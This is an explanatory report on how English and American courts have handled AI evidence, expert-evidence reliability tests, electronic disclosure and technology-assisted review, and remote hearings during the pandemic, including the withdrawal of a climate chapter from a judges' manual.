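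Baker and Hobart's discussion of facial recognition shows why the questions matter. The FBI reported an 86% match rate for its system when it compares an image with at least fifty possible matches from state driving-licence databases. They point out that this figure would not hold for a population unlike the one in the training data, such as another country's. A juror could also mistake the figure for the probability that the defendant is the person in the picture. It cannot be that, because if the software returns fifty candidates, at least forty-nine are the wrong person.

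Baker and Hobart also discuss programs that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Designers may build such a program to identify people who would benefit from parole or counselling, and a court may then use it for sentencing, even though nobody tested it for that purpose. Developers sometimes refuse to reveal how their software works because it is a trade secret. Baker and Hobart are sceptical of that excuse, because judges can order people to keep information confidential. They think that in most contexts a party should either disclose the important facts about its AI evidence or lose the right to use it.

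The *Daubert* factors are hard to apply to AI evidence. Once one court has tested a DNA method thoroughly, later courts can rely on the result, but Baker and Hobart expect no single case to settle whether AI evidence is admissible, because every system has its own algorithm, data and purpose. Dellefave (2026), a litigator who summarised the chapter for other lawyers, asks whether a court would be testing the sensors, the algorithm, the training data or the whole system. Dellefave also points out that a witness who vouches for a recording may be unable to tell whether it is a deepfake, meaning a realistic fake image or recording made with AI.

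The question format should remain fairly useful as the technology changes. The chapter's account of generative AI is already dated, as Baker and Hobart predicted, but a judge in 2030 will still need to know what a system was built for. The chapter suggests that judges "might well be skeptical" when a party cannot answer, but it does not say which answers are good enough, so two judges could hear the same answers and reach opposite rulings.

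### The withdrawal of the climate chapter

The fourth edition came out on 31 December 2025 with a 90-page chapter on climate science by Jessica Wentz, an environmental lawyer, and Radley Horton, a climate scientist, both affiliated with Columbia University. Many American cities and counties were suing oil companies over climate change at the time. On 29 January 2026, 27 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the Center demanding that it withdraw the chapter, which they called "advocacy-based". Some of them had also asked lawmakers to investigate the Center and possibly cut off its funding, according to E&E News' *Climate science removed from judicial manual after GOP complaints*.

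The Center gave way in eight days. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026) reports that the Center's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, told West Virginia's attorney general in a one-sentence letter on 6 February that the Center had omitted the chapter. Rosenberg gave no reason. According to Green Building Law Update's *Climate Change Chapter Omitted from Federal Courts Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2026), the Center added only a note in the appendix dating the omission.

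The National Academies kept the chapter on their own website for six months, and Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences, defended the review process in a letter to the *Wall Street Journal*. Attorneys general then asked the Trump administration to revoke both bodies' federal grants, and House Republicans asked it to consider barring the Academies from federal funding. In July President Trump ordered officials to examine the Academies' contracts and grants. Clark (2026), in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*, reports these events up to 7 August, when the Academies took the chapter down pending an independent review. Their statement, *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026), limits the review to how the chapter came about and excludes the validity of climate science.

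The critics had a serious complaint about authorship. Pielke (2026), in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*, reports that more than 40% of the chapter's text on attributing extreme weather to climate change came from a 2020 law review article led by Michael Burger, who also works with the law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing the oil companies. Wentz and Horton had co-written that article, so they were partly reusing their own words, but a judge in one of those lawsuits would want to know where the text came from. On the science, Wentz and Horton replied in the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Defense of Climate Science Reference Guide* (2026) that the statements the attorneys general objected to were findings of the UN's climate panel. They also said the chapter went through the same peer review as every other chapter, according to Scientific American's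 *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges' manual* (2026).

Pielke published the evidence of copied text in March, a month after the Center had dropped the chapter, so it can hardly explain the withdrawal. The Center could have reviewed the chapter first, or kept it and added a statement about the authors' affiliations. It did neither and gave no reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether it was persuaded or frightened. Either way, bench guidance held up badly under pressure. Judges' rulings are protected by judicial independence, but that did not protect a handbook whose publisher needs money from Congress. Nobody could have repealed a federal rule of evidence in eight days.

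The law on climate evidence stayed the same and parties could still call experts, which limited the damage. The AI chapter also survived. But if AI companies or state governments come to dislike a chapter on AI evidence, they now know that a letter can get a chapter removed.

### An English list of factors in place of a statute

English criminal courts had no equivalent of *Daubert*, and the Law Commission calls their approach to expert evidence "laissez-faire". A parliamentary committee raised concerns in March 2005, and the Law Commission consulted on a statutory test in 2009. Its *Expert Evidence Consultation Responses* records broad support from a committee of senior judges, the Crown Prosecution Service and the Criminal Bar Association, along with worries about time and cost.

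In March 2011 the Law Commission of England and Wales published a draft Criminal Evidence (Experts) Bill. The accompanying report used as examples four appeals over unreliable or conflicting expert evidence about ear prints, sudden infant deaths and shaken baby syndrome. Under the bill, a court would admit an expert's opinion only if it was soundly based and the grounds justified the strength of the opinion. An examiner who had compared two ear prints competently could meet the first condition but fail the second by claiming to be certain. Judges would start by presuming that an opinion was reliable. If the other side made a reasoned challenge or the judge had doubts, the judge would normally hold a hearing before swearing in the jury, and the party offering the evidence would have to prove its reliability.

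Ward (2013), in *Expert evidence and the Law Commission*, noted that the government was still "considering its response" two years after the Commission's report, and asked whether the courts could carry out the proposals without legislation. The government chose a similar approach in *The Government's response to the Law Commission report* (2013), published that November. Ministers accepted that the proposed test could reduce wrongful convictions but refused to enact it, because the extra hearings would cost money and the savings were uncertain without a robust estimate of how many cases involved unreliable expert evidence. Instead, they asked the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee to require more information about experts' evidence, and the Judicial College, which trains judges, to strengthen its guidance.

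The rule committee adopted as much of the Law Commission's report as it could. It amended the rules on what an expert's report must contain. In 2014 a new section of the Criminal Practice Directions, numbered 33A and later 19A, gave judges a list of reliability factors. These come from the Commission's report, and most have a counterpart in *Daubert*. The Criminal Bar Association's *Expert Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* explains how the amended rules and the new section fit together.

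| *Daubert* factor | Nearest factor in the Law Commission's list |
|---|---|
| Known or potential error rate | Whether the opinion takes proper account of the margin of uncertainty |
| Peer review and publication | How far other experts have reviewed the material, and what they think of it |
| Standards that control the method's use | Whether the expert followed established practice, or explained why not |
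| Wide acceptance among scientists | Where the opinion falls in the range of expert views |
| No direct counterpart | Quality of the data; completeness of the expert's information; reliance on other fields |

The direction contained the list of factors but left out most of the draft bill's rules for applying it. The bill would have given judges a duty to exclude unreliable opinions, with a burden of proof and a set procedure. It would also have told appeal courts to treat the ruling as a legal judgment rather than an exercise of discretion, so that they could correct it more readily. Under the direction, the common law still decided what was admissible, and judges could take the factors into account. Ministers also conceded that, although a judge may exclude prosecution evidence that would make the trial unfair, new rules could not create an equivalent power over a defence expert.

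Ministers had refused the statute because of the cost of hearings, but judges would need the same hearings and expert time to apply the direction's factors as rigorously as the bill required. If they applied the factors less rigorously, they would probably admit much the same evidence as before.

The courts supported the list through a series of cases, mainly about DNA profiles from tiny samples, which established that judges could admit expert evidence only if it was reliable. *'A new and more rigorous approach' to expert evidence in England and Wales?* reports that the direction cites *R v Dlugosz*, a then-recent decision on this point. The Law Commission's core principle therefore became law without an Act of Parliament, and the direction helped judges apply it. Lord Thomas, then Lord Chief Justice, called this "a novel way of implementing an excellent Report".

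It is much less clear whether trial judges exclude more bad science as a result. The Law Commission says it has "achieved a great deal" through the rules, the case law and new training for advocates, but it doesn't give figures for how often expert evidence is challenged or excluded. *Expert Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (2016), written two years after the direction, still describes better expert evidence as a potential opportunity. The government had rejected the bill partly because nobody knew the size of the problem, and without that baseline nobody could later show that the direction had reduced it.

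### Proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence

Rule 702 already gave American courts a reliability test with the force of law, but it governs expert witnesses, not software. No rule of evidence squarely forbids a police officer with no training in AI from telling the jury that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, according to an abstract by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. An expert who relied on the same output would have to show that the tool was reliable.

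The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules tried to close the gap with a new Rule 707. The draft, which Bexis (2025) reproduces, covers machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. The judge could admit this evidence only if the party offering it met Rule 702's requirements by showing that it would help the jury, rested on sufficient facts or data, and came from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Experts who use AI to write their reports would stay under Rule 702, because they testify in person.

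The committee approved the draft in May 2025, and the public could comment from August 2025 to 16 February 2026. There were two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Much of the reaction was hostile. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the draft dealt with speculative future needs, as Williams (2026) reports in *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative legal group, objected that "machine-generated", read literally, could include a computer printout. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers and seldom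 agrees with the foundation, also found the rule too broad.

The complaint about wording is the strongest of these, because a rule that made lawyers defend every printout would waste a lot of court time. The complaint about redundancy is weaker. It holds when an expert presents the output, but Bellin's police officer is not an expert. Judges can still use Rule 403 to exclude evidence that is much more likely to mislead a jury than to inform it, but that leaves the decision to each judge's discretion, which the draft was meant to narrow.

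*Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026), a timeline by the law firm Proskauer, ends in June 2026. That month the Standing Committee, which supervises the advisory committees, sent the rule back for revision and further study, along with a separate project on deepfakes. The advisory committee planned a small conference for the autumn. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Bellin proposes using the law of hearsay, which limits when witnesses can repeat statements made out of court.

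Two years after the committee first published its ideas on AI evidence, federal judges have no rule specific to it. They have the existing rules and Baker and Hobart's chapter, which the Center can remove as easily as it removed the chapter on climate.

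## Electronic documents and machine-assisted review, 1999 to 2022

Lawyers used software to look for evidence long before anyone offered AI output as evidence. They used it during document disclosure (called discovery in the United States), the stage before trial when each side gives the other the relevant documents it holds, including those that harm its own case. In England and Wales, the Civil Procedure Rules, in force since 1999, require each party to make a "reasonable search" for these documents. Whether a search is reasonable depends on how many documents there are, how complicated the case is, how hard a document is to retrieve and how much it is likely to matter.

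Email made that test hard to apply. Senior Master Whitaker, who managed High Court cases before trial, explained why in *Goodale v Ministry of Justice* (2009), in a passage that Matthews (2016) quotes in *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd*. People usually know what paper documents they have and only need to find and review them. They often don't know how many emails they have or where they are stored, because copies collect on servers, personal computers and backup tapes, sometimes in another country. Collecting a file can also alter its metadata, such as the record of when it was created. So the parties had to agree how far to search, or a judge had to decide for them, before anyone knew how much material there was.

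Mistakes with electronic documents were expensive. In *Digicel v Cable & Wireless* (2008) a judge ordered the defendants to repeat their search at an extra cost of about £2 million. The following year Barclays Bank won a case, but the court halved the costs it could recover because it had handled its electronic documents badly, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2010).

Both cases came after the courts had issued written guidance on the subject. Whitaker dated the general move to electronic documents to around 2000, and from October 2005 a paragraph in a practice direction told parties to discuss the scope of their electronic searches. Judges in both *Digicel* and the Barclays case criticised how the parties had followed it, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The first guidance therefore came about five years after the move to electronic documents, and the courts took another five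 to replace it with something stronger.

### Practice Direction 31B and its questionnaire

The replacement included a questionnaire about each side's electronic documents. In *Goodale*, Whitaker did not know enough about the Ministry of Justice's records to decide how it should search them, so he ordered the ministry to fill in a draft of the questionnaire, which the rule committee was still considering, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Government bodies and e-disclosure*.

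The final text, the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 31B*, applies mainly to larger civil cases started on or after 1 October 2010. Before the first procedural hearing, lawyers must discuss what electronic documents their clients hold, where they are, and which tools might reduce the cost of searching them. If one side searches without that discussion, the court can order it to search again, as happened in *Digicel*.

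The questionnaire asks for date ranges, the people whose files need searching, the types of message they used, and any keywords or other automated methods. Someone must sign a statement that the answers are true. But parties only have to exchange the questionnaire if a judge orders them to, and the direction suggests that they may find it helpful "in some cases". The direction's drafters relied on much the same goodwill that had failed after 2005, although judges now had a standard form to impose on parties who could not agree.

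The passage on searching has lasted better. It allows "Keyword Searches or other automated methods of searching" where reading every document would be unreasonable, but warns that automated searches alone can miss important documents or produce too many irrelevant ones. It recommends additional checks, such as having people read certain categories of document. The passage names no product, and in 2016 a judge could apply it to software it does not mention.

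### The disclosure pilot and what lawyers thought of it

The next reform was much more ambitious. It began on 1 January 2019 as a pilot, Practice Direction 51U, in the Business and Property Courts, the specialist commercial courts in London and other large cities. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the judge who then headed the Chancery Division, said it was "intended to effect a culture change" among litigators who searched too widely and cooperated too little. The Master of the Rolls made the practice direction in the usual way, according to the Ministry of Justice's *CPR 100th PD Update*.

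The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 57AD* made the pilot permanent with substantially the same text. Each side must hand over documents it knows to be harmful to its case, whether or not a judge orders any search. A party that wants more has to ask for it issue by issue. The parties list the main disputed issues that need documents to resolve and propose one of five disclosure models for each. Model A covers only the harmful documents a party already knows about, and Model B adds the key documents behind each side's case. Model C is a request for particular documents or narrow classes of them. Model D requires a reasonable search on the issue. Model E, for exceptional cases, requires a wider search that also covers documents that might only lead to other useful ones. The parties record the issues and proposed models in a form called the Disclosure Review Document, along with details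 of their data and cost estimates.

The courts appointed Rachael Mulheron, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, as official monitor. She wrote three interim reports. In the third, she analysed responses to a questionnaire she sent to lawyers in October 2019. She received 71 responses totalling more than 750 pages, according to the university's *Disclosure Pilot in the Business and Property Courts*. HSF Kramer's *Judicial update on operation of the disclosure pilot scheme* (2020) gives the main results.

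| Aim of the pilot | Said it had succeeded | Said it had failed or made things worse | Could not say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save costs | 4% | 85% | 10% |
| More accurate disclosure | 16% | 42% | 42% |
| Less work for the courts | 2% | 71% | 27% |
| A change of culture | 6% | 78% | 16% |

According to the Law Gazette, Mulheron pointed out that people had responded when the pilot was only 11 months old, too early to know its overall effect on costs, and that several had clearly responded because they had concerns. The pilot put most of the work at the start of a case, so any savings would come later. Her respondents were lawyers, who know the courts' workload only second-hand, and in September 2020 she was still planning to survey the judges.

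The Disclosure Working Group, the judges and lawyers behind the pilot, responded by proposing to simplify it in its *Update on the operation of the Disclosure Pilot Scheme*. Parties who wanted only Models A and B would not have to complete the long form, and others could skip questions that did not apply to them. Companies would send fewer notices telling staff to preserve documents. The rule committee received a request to extend the pilot to the end of 2021, and the Ministry of Justice's *CPR 136 PD Update* (2021) added a simpler regime for less complex claims.

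Practice Direction 57AD made the disclosure pilot permanent on 1 October 2022. A draft in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Practice Direction 57AD* (2022) shows the changes as edits to the pilot's text, starting with the title, where "Disclosure pilot for" became "Disclosure in". The practice direction replaces most of the formal rules on document disclosure in these courts and prevails where the two conflict, although those rules would normally outrank it.

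The head of the King's Bench Division set up a new working group on disclosure in 2024. Its survey ran from November 2025 to February 2026 and drew 215 responses. The Disclosure Review Working Group's *Review of Disclosure in the Business and Property Courts* (2026) reports that 19% thought the reforms had succeeded and 64% did not. Two-thirds said that disclosure now took a larger share of a case's total cost, and among those, 36% put the increase above 25%. When asked about a recent search of their own, 54% thought it would have cost less under the old rules and 7% thought it would have cost more. In 20 examples from respondents, the cost per disclosed document ranged from £4 to £333. Only 23% had seen a case that used the simpler regime the courts added in 2021.

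The two surveys had very similar results, although they took place six years apart and the second came after several rounds of simplification. Complaints about a new procedure usually fade as people learn it, so the working group has good reason to treat these as more than early difficulties. But in *Henshaw J Talk to Leeds Business & Property Courts Forum*, Henshaw (2026), a High Court judge, warned that people with strong and often negative views are more likely to answer such surveys. His summary of the responses was unofficial, and he used AI to help condense them. Both surveys also collected opinions about cost, and the growing volume of data in an average case would have raised costs under any rules.

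Better evidence was available. Every Disclosure Review Document with a search-based model contains cost estimates, which a monitor could have compared with what the parties eventually spent. Courts outside the scheme kept the old rules, so they could have provided a rough comparison, at least for similar claims. The English judges appointed an independent monitor and asked users twice, a more serious evaluation than American judges made of cameras, but they had no comparison group.

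Respondents liked parts of the scheme, particularly the duty to hand over known harmful documents. The lawyers whose views Henshaw summarised disliked the section of the form that lists issues, which one respondent said took 25 to 40 hours of a senior solicitor's time. Many specialists praised the section on where the data is stored. They also reported that document reviewers ignore the five models and mark each document relevant or not. Henshaw's summary suggests that the drafters went wrong by asking lawyers to argue about issues before looking at the data. The working group hopes to consult in late 2026 or early 2027 on simplifying the scheme, and is not proposing a simple return to the old rules.

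### A lighter experiment in the Seventh Circuit

In May 2009 a committee in the US Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, began a pilot on electronic discovery. The committee wrote principles on cooperation between the parties, and participating judges applied them by standing order in selected civil cases. The Seventh Circuit Electronic Discovery Pilot Program's *Report on Phase One* describes how a magistrate judge mediated the compromises that produced the text.

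The first phase of the Seventh Circuit's electronic discovery pilot program ran from October 2009 to March 2010. The program's committee then surveyed 13 judges, who all replied but left many answers blank, and 285 lawyers, of whom 133 replied, according to Axley's *Seventh Circuit Electronic Discovery Pilot Program* (2010). One worry was that a duty to cooperate might stop lawyers from fighting for their clients. GovLoop's *7th Circuit eDiscovery Pilot Program Committee Issues Phase 1 Report* records that 74% of the lawyers who answered saw no effect on their ability to fight for clients, 22% said the principles helped, and 4% said they hurt.

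The second phase, from May 2010 to May 2012, involved 40 judges and 296 cases, according to IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver. The committee's final report called the effects "overwhelmingly positive", but only "in those cases in which the Principles had a perceived effect", as quoted in eDiscovery Law's *Seventh Circuit Electronic Discovery Pilot Program Issues Final Report on Phase Two*. That excludes every case where nobody noticed a difference, and those were the majority on the question about representing clients. In 2013 the committee published a model discovery plan and case management order, according to IAALS's *Seventh Circuit Electronic Discovery Pilot Program Approves Model Discovery Plan* (2013), and judges elsewhere could copy them.

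The English scheme required a long form and a fixed timetable in nearly every case in the courts it covered, and most of its users resented it. The Seventh Circuit's scheme asked the parties to talk to each other in cases that judges had selected, and most of its users noticed little effect or approved. This difference probably has more to do with how much work each scheme created than with national attitudes. The American surveys do not show that the Seventh Circuit's principles cut costs either.

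### How technology-assisted review works

Cooperation reduces arguments about a search, but somebody still has to read the documents. Junior lawyers can read a few thousand letters, but having them read millions of emails costs too much. Technology-assisted review, also called predictive coding, addresses this problem. The software learns from a lawyer's sample decisions which documents are relevant, then ranks or sorts the rest. Judge Andrew Peck compared it to an email spam filter in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), the first American federal decision to accept it.

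Suppose a company holds 100,000 documents that might bear on a lawsuit, and 10,000 of them are relevant, although nobody knows this yet. The process runs roughly as follows.

1. The lawyers remove duplicates and set aside files with little or no text, such as photographs, for people to check by hand.
2. One senior lawyer who knows the case reads a sample of, say, 1,600 documents and marks each as relevant or not. This sample is the seed set, or training set.
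3. The software looks for the language and concepts that distinguish the relevant documents, and gives all 100,000 a score.
4. The team picks a cut-off. Here it takes the 20,000 documents with the highest scores, and people read those before handing any over.
5. The team checks what it has left behind by reading a random sample of the documents below the cut-off.

Suppose that the results are these.

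| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | 8,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 |
| Below the cut-off | 2,000 | 78,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search found, here 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of found documents that are relevant, here 8,000 out of 20,000, or 40%. A lower cut-off would raise recall, but people would have to read more irrelevant documents.

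The team can count the top row because people read those documents, but it has to estimate the second row. If it reads a random 2,000 of the 80,000 rejected documents and finds 50 relevant ones, or 2.5%, that suggests about 2,000 relevant documents remain among the rejects. Estimated recall is then 8,000 divided by 10,000, or 80%. Because of chance in the sample, the true figure probably lies between about 76% and 85%, and a larger sample would narrow that range. People have read about 24,000 documents instead of 100,000, and they can estimate how much they missed.

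In the method that Matthews describes in *Pyrrho*, lawyers train the software in rounds. In each round, they review a sample of documents without seeing how the software classified them. A senior lawyer reviews any disagreements and feeds the correct answers back to the software. There are usually at least three rounds, and they continue until the number of disagreements falls within a limit the parties have agreed. The software needs new training for each case, so it is seldom worth the trouble for small collections of documents.

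### Accuracy compared with human reviewers

Many lawyers assumed that having a person read every document was the most reliable method of review. The study that did most to change this view was *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (2011), by Maura Grossman, a lawyer at a New York firm, and Gordon Cormack. It used data from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference, where research teams had competed to find the relevant documents in a shared collection. It compared the results of two teams that used technology-assisted review with what the conference's assessors could have achieved by reading the whole collection.

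An Irish judge later summarised the 2009 results in a judgment that Matthews quotes. Manual review had average recall of 59.3% and precision of 31.7%, compared with 76.7% and 84.7% for technology-assisted review. At those rates, if 10,000 documents were relevant, manual reviewers would find about 5,900 of them and wrongly select about 12,800 others, while teams using the software would find about 7,700 and wrongly select about 1,400.

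The comparison covers only two teams, so it is better evidence that machine-assisted review "can be" superior, as the title says, than that it is superior for every lawyer who uses the software. Assessors in a research exercise may also read less carefully than lawyers with a client. The more durable finding is that human review was much worse than people had supposed. Another study that the Irish judge mentioned reported recall for human review of between 20% and 83%.

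By 2026 many English practitioners regarded technology-assisted review as mature, and some told the Disclosure Review Working Group that large teams of human readers might not match it. There is less evidence on generative AI in document review, because the surveys record practitioners' opinions of the software, not its accuracy. EDRM's *Generative AI Survey #1* questioned volunteers from the electronic discovery organisation's own working group and advises against generalising from their answers.

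### Three courts approve the method

No legislature told courts to accept technology-assisted review. Judges approved it case by case under rules that predated it.

In *Da Silva Moore*, women who had worked for an advertising group sued it for sex discrimination, and more than three million documents had to be searched. Both sides had agreed to use the software but disagreed about how. The plaintiffs argued, among other things, that nobody could tell whether its results would be accurate. Peck rejected that argument in February 2012. He called the idea that manual review is the gold standard "a myth", and compared lawyers choosing keywords to children playing Go Fish, because they guess at words without seeing the other side's documents. Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations* records that he cited their article. A district judge upheld the decision that April, noting that no review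 method guarantees perfection. HSF Kramer's *Use of predictive coding for e-disclosure endorsed by English High Court* (2016) reports that by March 2015 another New York federal decision had called it "black letter law" that courts would let a party use the method if it wanted to.

The Irish dispute was harder because one side objected to the software altogether. Fullam (2015), in *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation Ltd and Others v Quinn and Others*, dealt with a claim that the defendants had conspired to take €455 million of assets from a failed bank. A keyword search had produced 1.7 million documents, which the bank's lawyers cut to 680,809 by removing duplicates and documents in other languages. The bank's expert expected that, with the software, people would read less than 10% of these. The bank's solicitor estimated that ten reviewers would take nine months to read them all, at a cost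 of €2 million, while the defendants' expert estimated 113 days and €220,000.

The defendants argued that software could not satisfy the Irish rule on discovery, which still followed English rules of 1883. Fullam found nothing in the rule that required people to read every document. He reasoned that even if the software was only as accurate as people, it would still be quicker and cheaper. He required transparency, meaning that someone must be able to verify each stage independently and that the other side should have some part in making sure the method is reliable. The Irish Court of Appeal later approved the method too, according to A&L Goodbody's *Technology Assisted Review in e-Discovery Endorsed by the Irish Court of Appeal*.

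England followed in February 2016 with *Pyrrho*, a dispute about payments by company directors. The company's backup tapes held more than 17.6 million files, or 3.1 million without duplicates. Master Matthews had watched lawyers see early versions of such software in the mid-1980s, and he found no English decision on it. He gave ten reasons for approving it:

1. Experience abroad, though limited, suggested that the software could be useful.
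2. No evidence showed that it was less accurate than people, and some suggested it was more accurate.
3. It would apply one senior lawyer's judgment consistently, where dozens or even hundreds of junior reviewers would each apply their own.
4. Nothing in the rules or practice directions prohibited it.
5. There were more than three million documents to consider.
6. Reading them all would cost at least several million pounds, which was unreasonable under Practice Direction 31B.
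7. The estimates for the software ran from about £182,000 to £469,000, plus monthly hosting charges of £16,000 to £21,000.
8. The claims were worth tens of millions of pounds, so that cost was proportionate.
9. The trial was more than a year away, which left time to try something else if the software failed.
10. The parties had agreed to use it, and on how.

Most of these reasons concern the particular case, and Matthews said that approval elsewhere would depend on the circumstances. The general reasons have less support than they appear to, because the three judgments that agree are not independent tests. On accuracy, Matthews relied on the American and Irish judgments, Fullam had considered Peck's, and Peck had drawn on Grossman and Cormack. Courts in three countries therefore relied on much the same small body of research, though it was good research and the judges had little else.

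### From permission to expectation

By 2022 the English courts expected lawyers to consider technology-assisted review. Practice Direction 57AD requires the parties to discuss it whenever a search is needed, and a judge can order them to use particular software. The Ministry of Justice's *Disclosure Review Document* asks parties who have decided against it to explain why, particularly when there are more than 50,000 documents to review. Courts took nearly the opposite approach to generative AI, and many asked lawyers who had used it to declare that they had.

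The English text does not make the software compulsory, and users seem to prefer this, since 67% of respondents to the 2025–26 survey opposed making it mandatory above a set data volume. Some parts of the scheme hinder the software's use. The notes to the form warn that many separate Model C requests can undermine technology-assisted review, because the software has to assess the same documents against a slightly different question each time.

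The direction does not address generative AI, and the working group is considering whether to clarify that it counts as technology-assisted review. Respondents want guidance on which uses are acceptable, how to check the results and what to tell the other side about prompts. In the meantime, judges and lawyers are offering their own advice. Henshaw recently advised the parties in one case to use AI rather than word searches for certain important documents, as they had earlier in the case. Shahid writes in the *Law Gazette* that the lack of guidance has slowed adoption, and that ILTA, a legal technology association, has published its own guide.

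### How far the precedent carries over to generative AI

Technology-assisted review is the nearest precedent for the courts' response to generative AI. In both cases, software took over work that lawyers had done by reading, and judges had to decide whether a lawyer could still take responsibility for the result. For technology-assisted review, judges settled this question without a statute. They kept the existing standard of a reasonable search and let lawyers use software to meet it, as long as the method was open to inspection.

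The method can be tested statistically because the software marks each document as relevant or not, and a lawyer can check a random sample of those answers. A legal argument written by ChatGPT has no equivalent of recall. Its citations can be checked, but lawyers have to check every one, which saves less labour. A search may still be reasonable if it misses a fifth of the relevant documents, but no judge would accept a brief in which a fifth of the cases were invented.

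Opponents also had a say in whether the software was used. In *Da Silva Moore* and *Pyrrho* they had agreed to it, and in *Quinn* they could question experts' evidence about it before the court approved it. They had a strong interest in finding any documents a poor method would miss, and they could object in advance. By contrast, when a lawyer drafts a submission with AI, the other side usually sees only the finished text, after it has reached the judge.

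Unlike chatbots, technology-assisted review was used by well-funded litigants with specialist suppliers and a senior lawyer to train the software. Judges could expect them to understand a sampling protocol. The price kept most other people away, and smaller firms still said in the 2025–26 survey that they struggled to pay for it. Anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot to write a court document, including litigants in person, who may not know that it needs checking.

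## Remote hearings in the pandemic, 2020 to 2022

A remote hearing is one that some or all participants join by phone or video. Most lawyers and litigants in England and Wales attended their first during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Patton's *Civil procedure rules*. Judges in criminal cases had already been able to take witnesses' evidence by video link for years. HMCTS was also building its own video hearings service, which was tested in civil, family and tax cases up to March 2020 (HMCTS, *Video Hearings Process Evaluation Phase 2*). That service could not yet handle large numbers of hearings. HMCTS instead used Cloud Video Platform, an off-the-shelf product it already had under contract (Clark, 2021, *Evaluation of remote hearings during the COVID 19 pandemic*).

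### Ten days in March 2020

On Monday 16 March the Ministry of Justice was still insisting on business as usual, according to City AM's *Courts scramble to move online as coronavirus hits trials*. The next day Lord Burnett, then Lord Chief Justice, called for an immediate increase in phone and video hearings.

On Thursday 19 March Burnett sent civil and family judges a longer message, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Civil and Family Courts*. He told them that the rules were already flexible enough to allow almost any hearing by phone or video, and that remote attendance was now the default. HMCTS was working on better equipment, he wrote, but "in the meantime we have phones, some video facilities and Skype". He warned that a phone hearing was very unlikely to work for some litigants in person, including people who were homeless, had learning disabilities or had serious mental health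 problems.

By that Thursday the specialist commercial courts had already revised their own working instructions, the Business and Property Courts' *Protocol Regarding Remote Hearings* (2020). On Friday 20 March senior judges published a version for all the civil courts. Under this protocol, the judge or court staff proposed a remote hearing by a named method, a hearing in court with precautions, or a postponement. Parties who disagreed could write in, and the judge then decided. The suggested methods included an ordinary phone call, and judges could use any other technology that the participants had. If no better equipment was available, the court could record the hearing on a mobile phone.

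On 23 March 2020, Burnett's *Review of court arrangements due to COVID-19* stopped new jury trials, which he said courts could not hold remotely. He told civil and family judges to bring people into a courtroom only if a remote hearing was impossible and the room was safe.

On 24 March 2020 the Master of the Rolls and the Lord Chancellor signed Practice Direction 51Y, a four-paragraph text published in the Ministry of Justice's *116th Update* (2020). It took effect the next day. They made it under rule 51.2, which they later also used to freeze repossessions. It let a judge hold a fully remote hearing in private if it was not practicable to relay it to a court building and privacy was necessary for the proper administration of justice. If a journalist could join, the hearing counted as public. The court had to record a private hearing where practicable, and anyone could later apply to hear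 the recording in a court building.

The Coronavirus Act became law on 25 March, a day after the direction that referred to it. The direction was to expire with the Act "in accordance with section 75", but the expiry provision is in section 89. The drafters had presumably worked from an earlier version of the bill, and a later version of the direction corrects the number. On 26 March the judges reissued their protocol to take account of the direction and the Act. A further practice direction clarified 51Y from 2 April, according to the government's *Practice direction update 118 extension of time limits*.

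Because the courts moved so quickly, they produced many separate documents. The Transparency Project, a legal education charity, cites a count of 124 containing judicial guidance or procedural changes across the different courts. Lawyers had to find the relevant ones before they could tell a client what to expect.

### What judges could do without Parliament

English judges could hold most civil hearings by phone or video under their existing powers, but statutes from 1925 and 1981 restricting courtroom photographs and recordings prevented them from showing those hearings to the public online.

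| Step | Who could allow it in spring 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hold a civil hearing by phone or video | The judge, under existing rules |
| Let a journalist log in to a remote hearing | The judge |
| Let people follow a hearing through live text | The judge, under inherent powers and the 2011 guidance on Twitter |
| Stream a fully remote hearing to the public | The judge, but only because of the Coronavirus Act |
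| Stream a trial held partly in a courtroom | Nobody, apart from exceptions such as the Court of Appeal |
| Hold more types of criminal hearing by video or phone | Parliament, through temporary changes to several statutes |

Parliament gave courts a temporary power to stream hearings under section 85A of the Courts Act 2003, inserted by the *Coronavirus Act 2020, Schedule 25*. The power applied only to hearings held wholly by video or wholly by audio. Parliament also made it an offence to record a remote hearing without authority, because the older offences assumed a physical courtroom. The new offence was broad enough to cover a litigant who took a screenshot of their own face while taking part.

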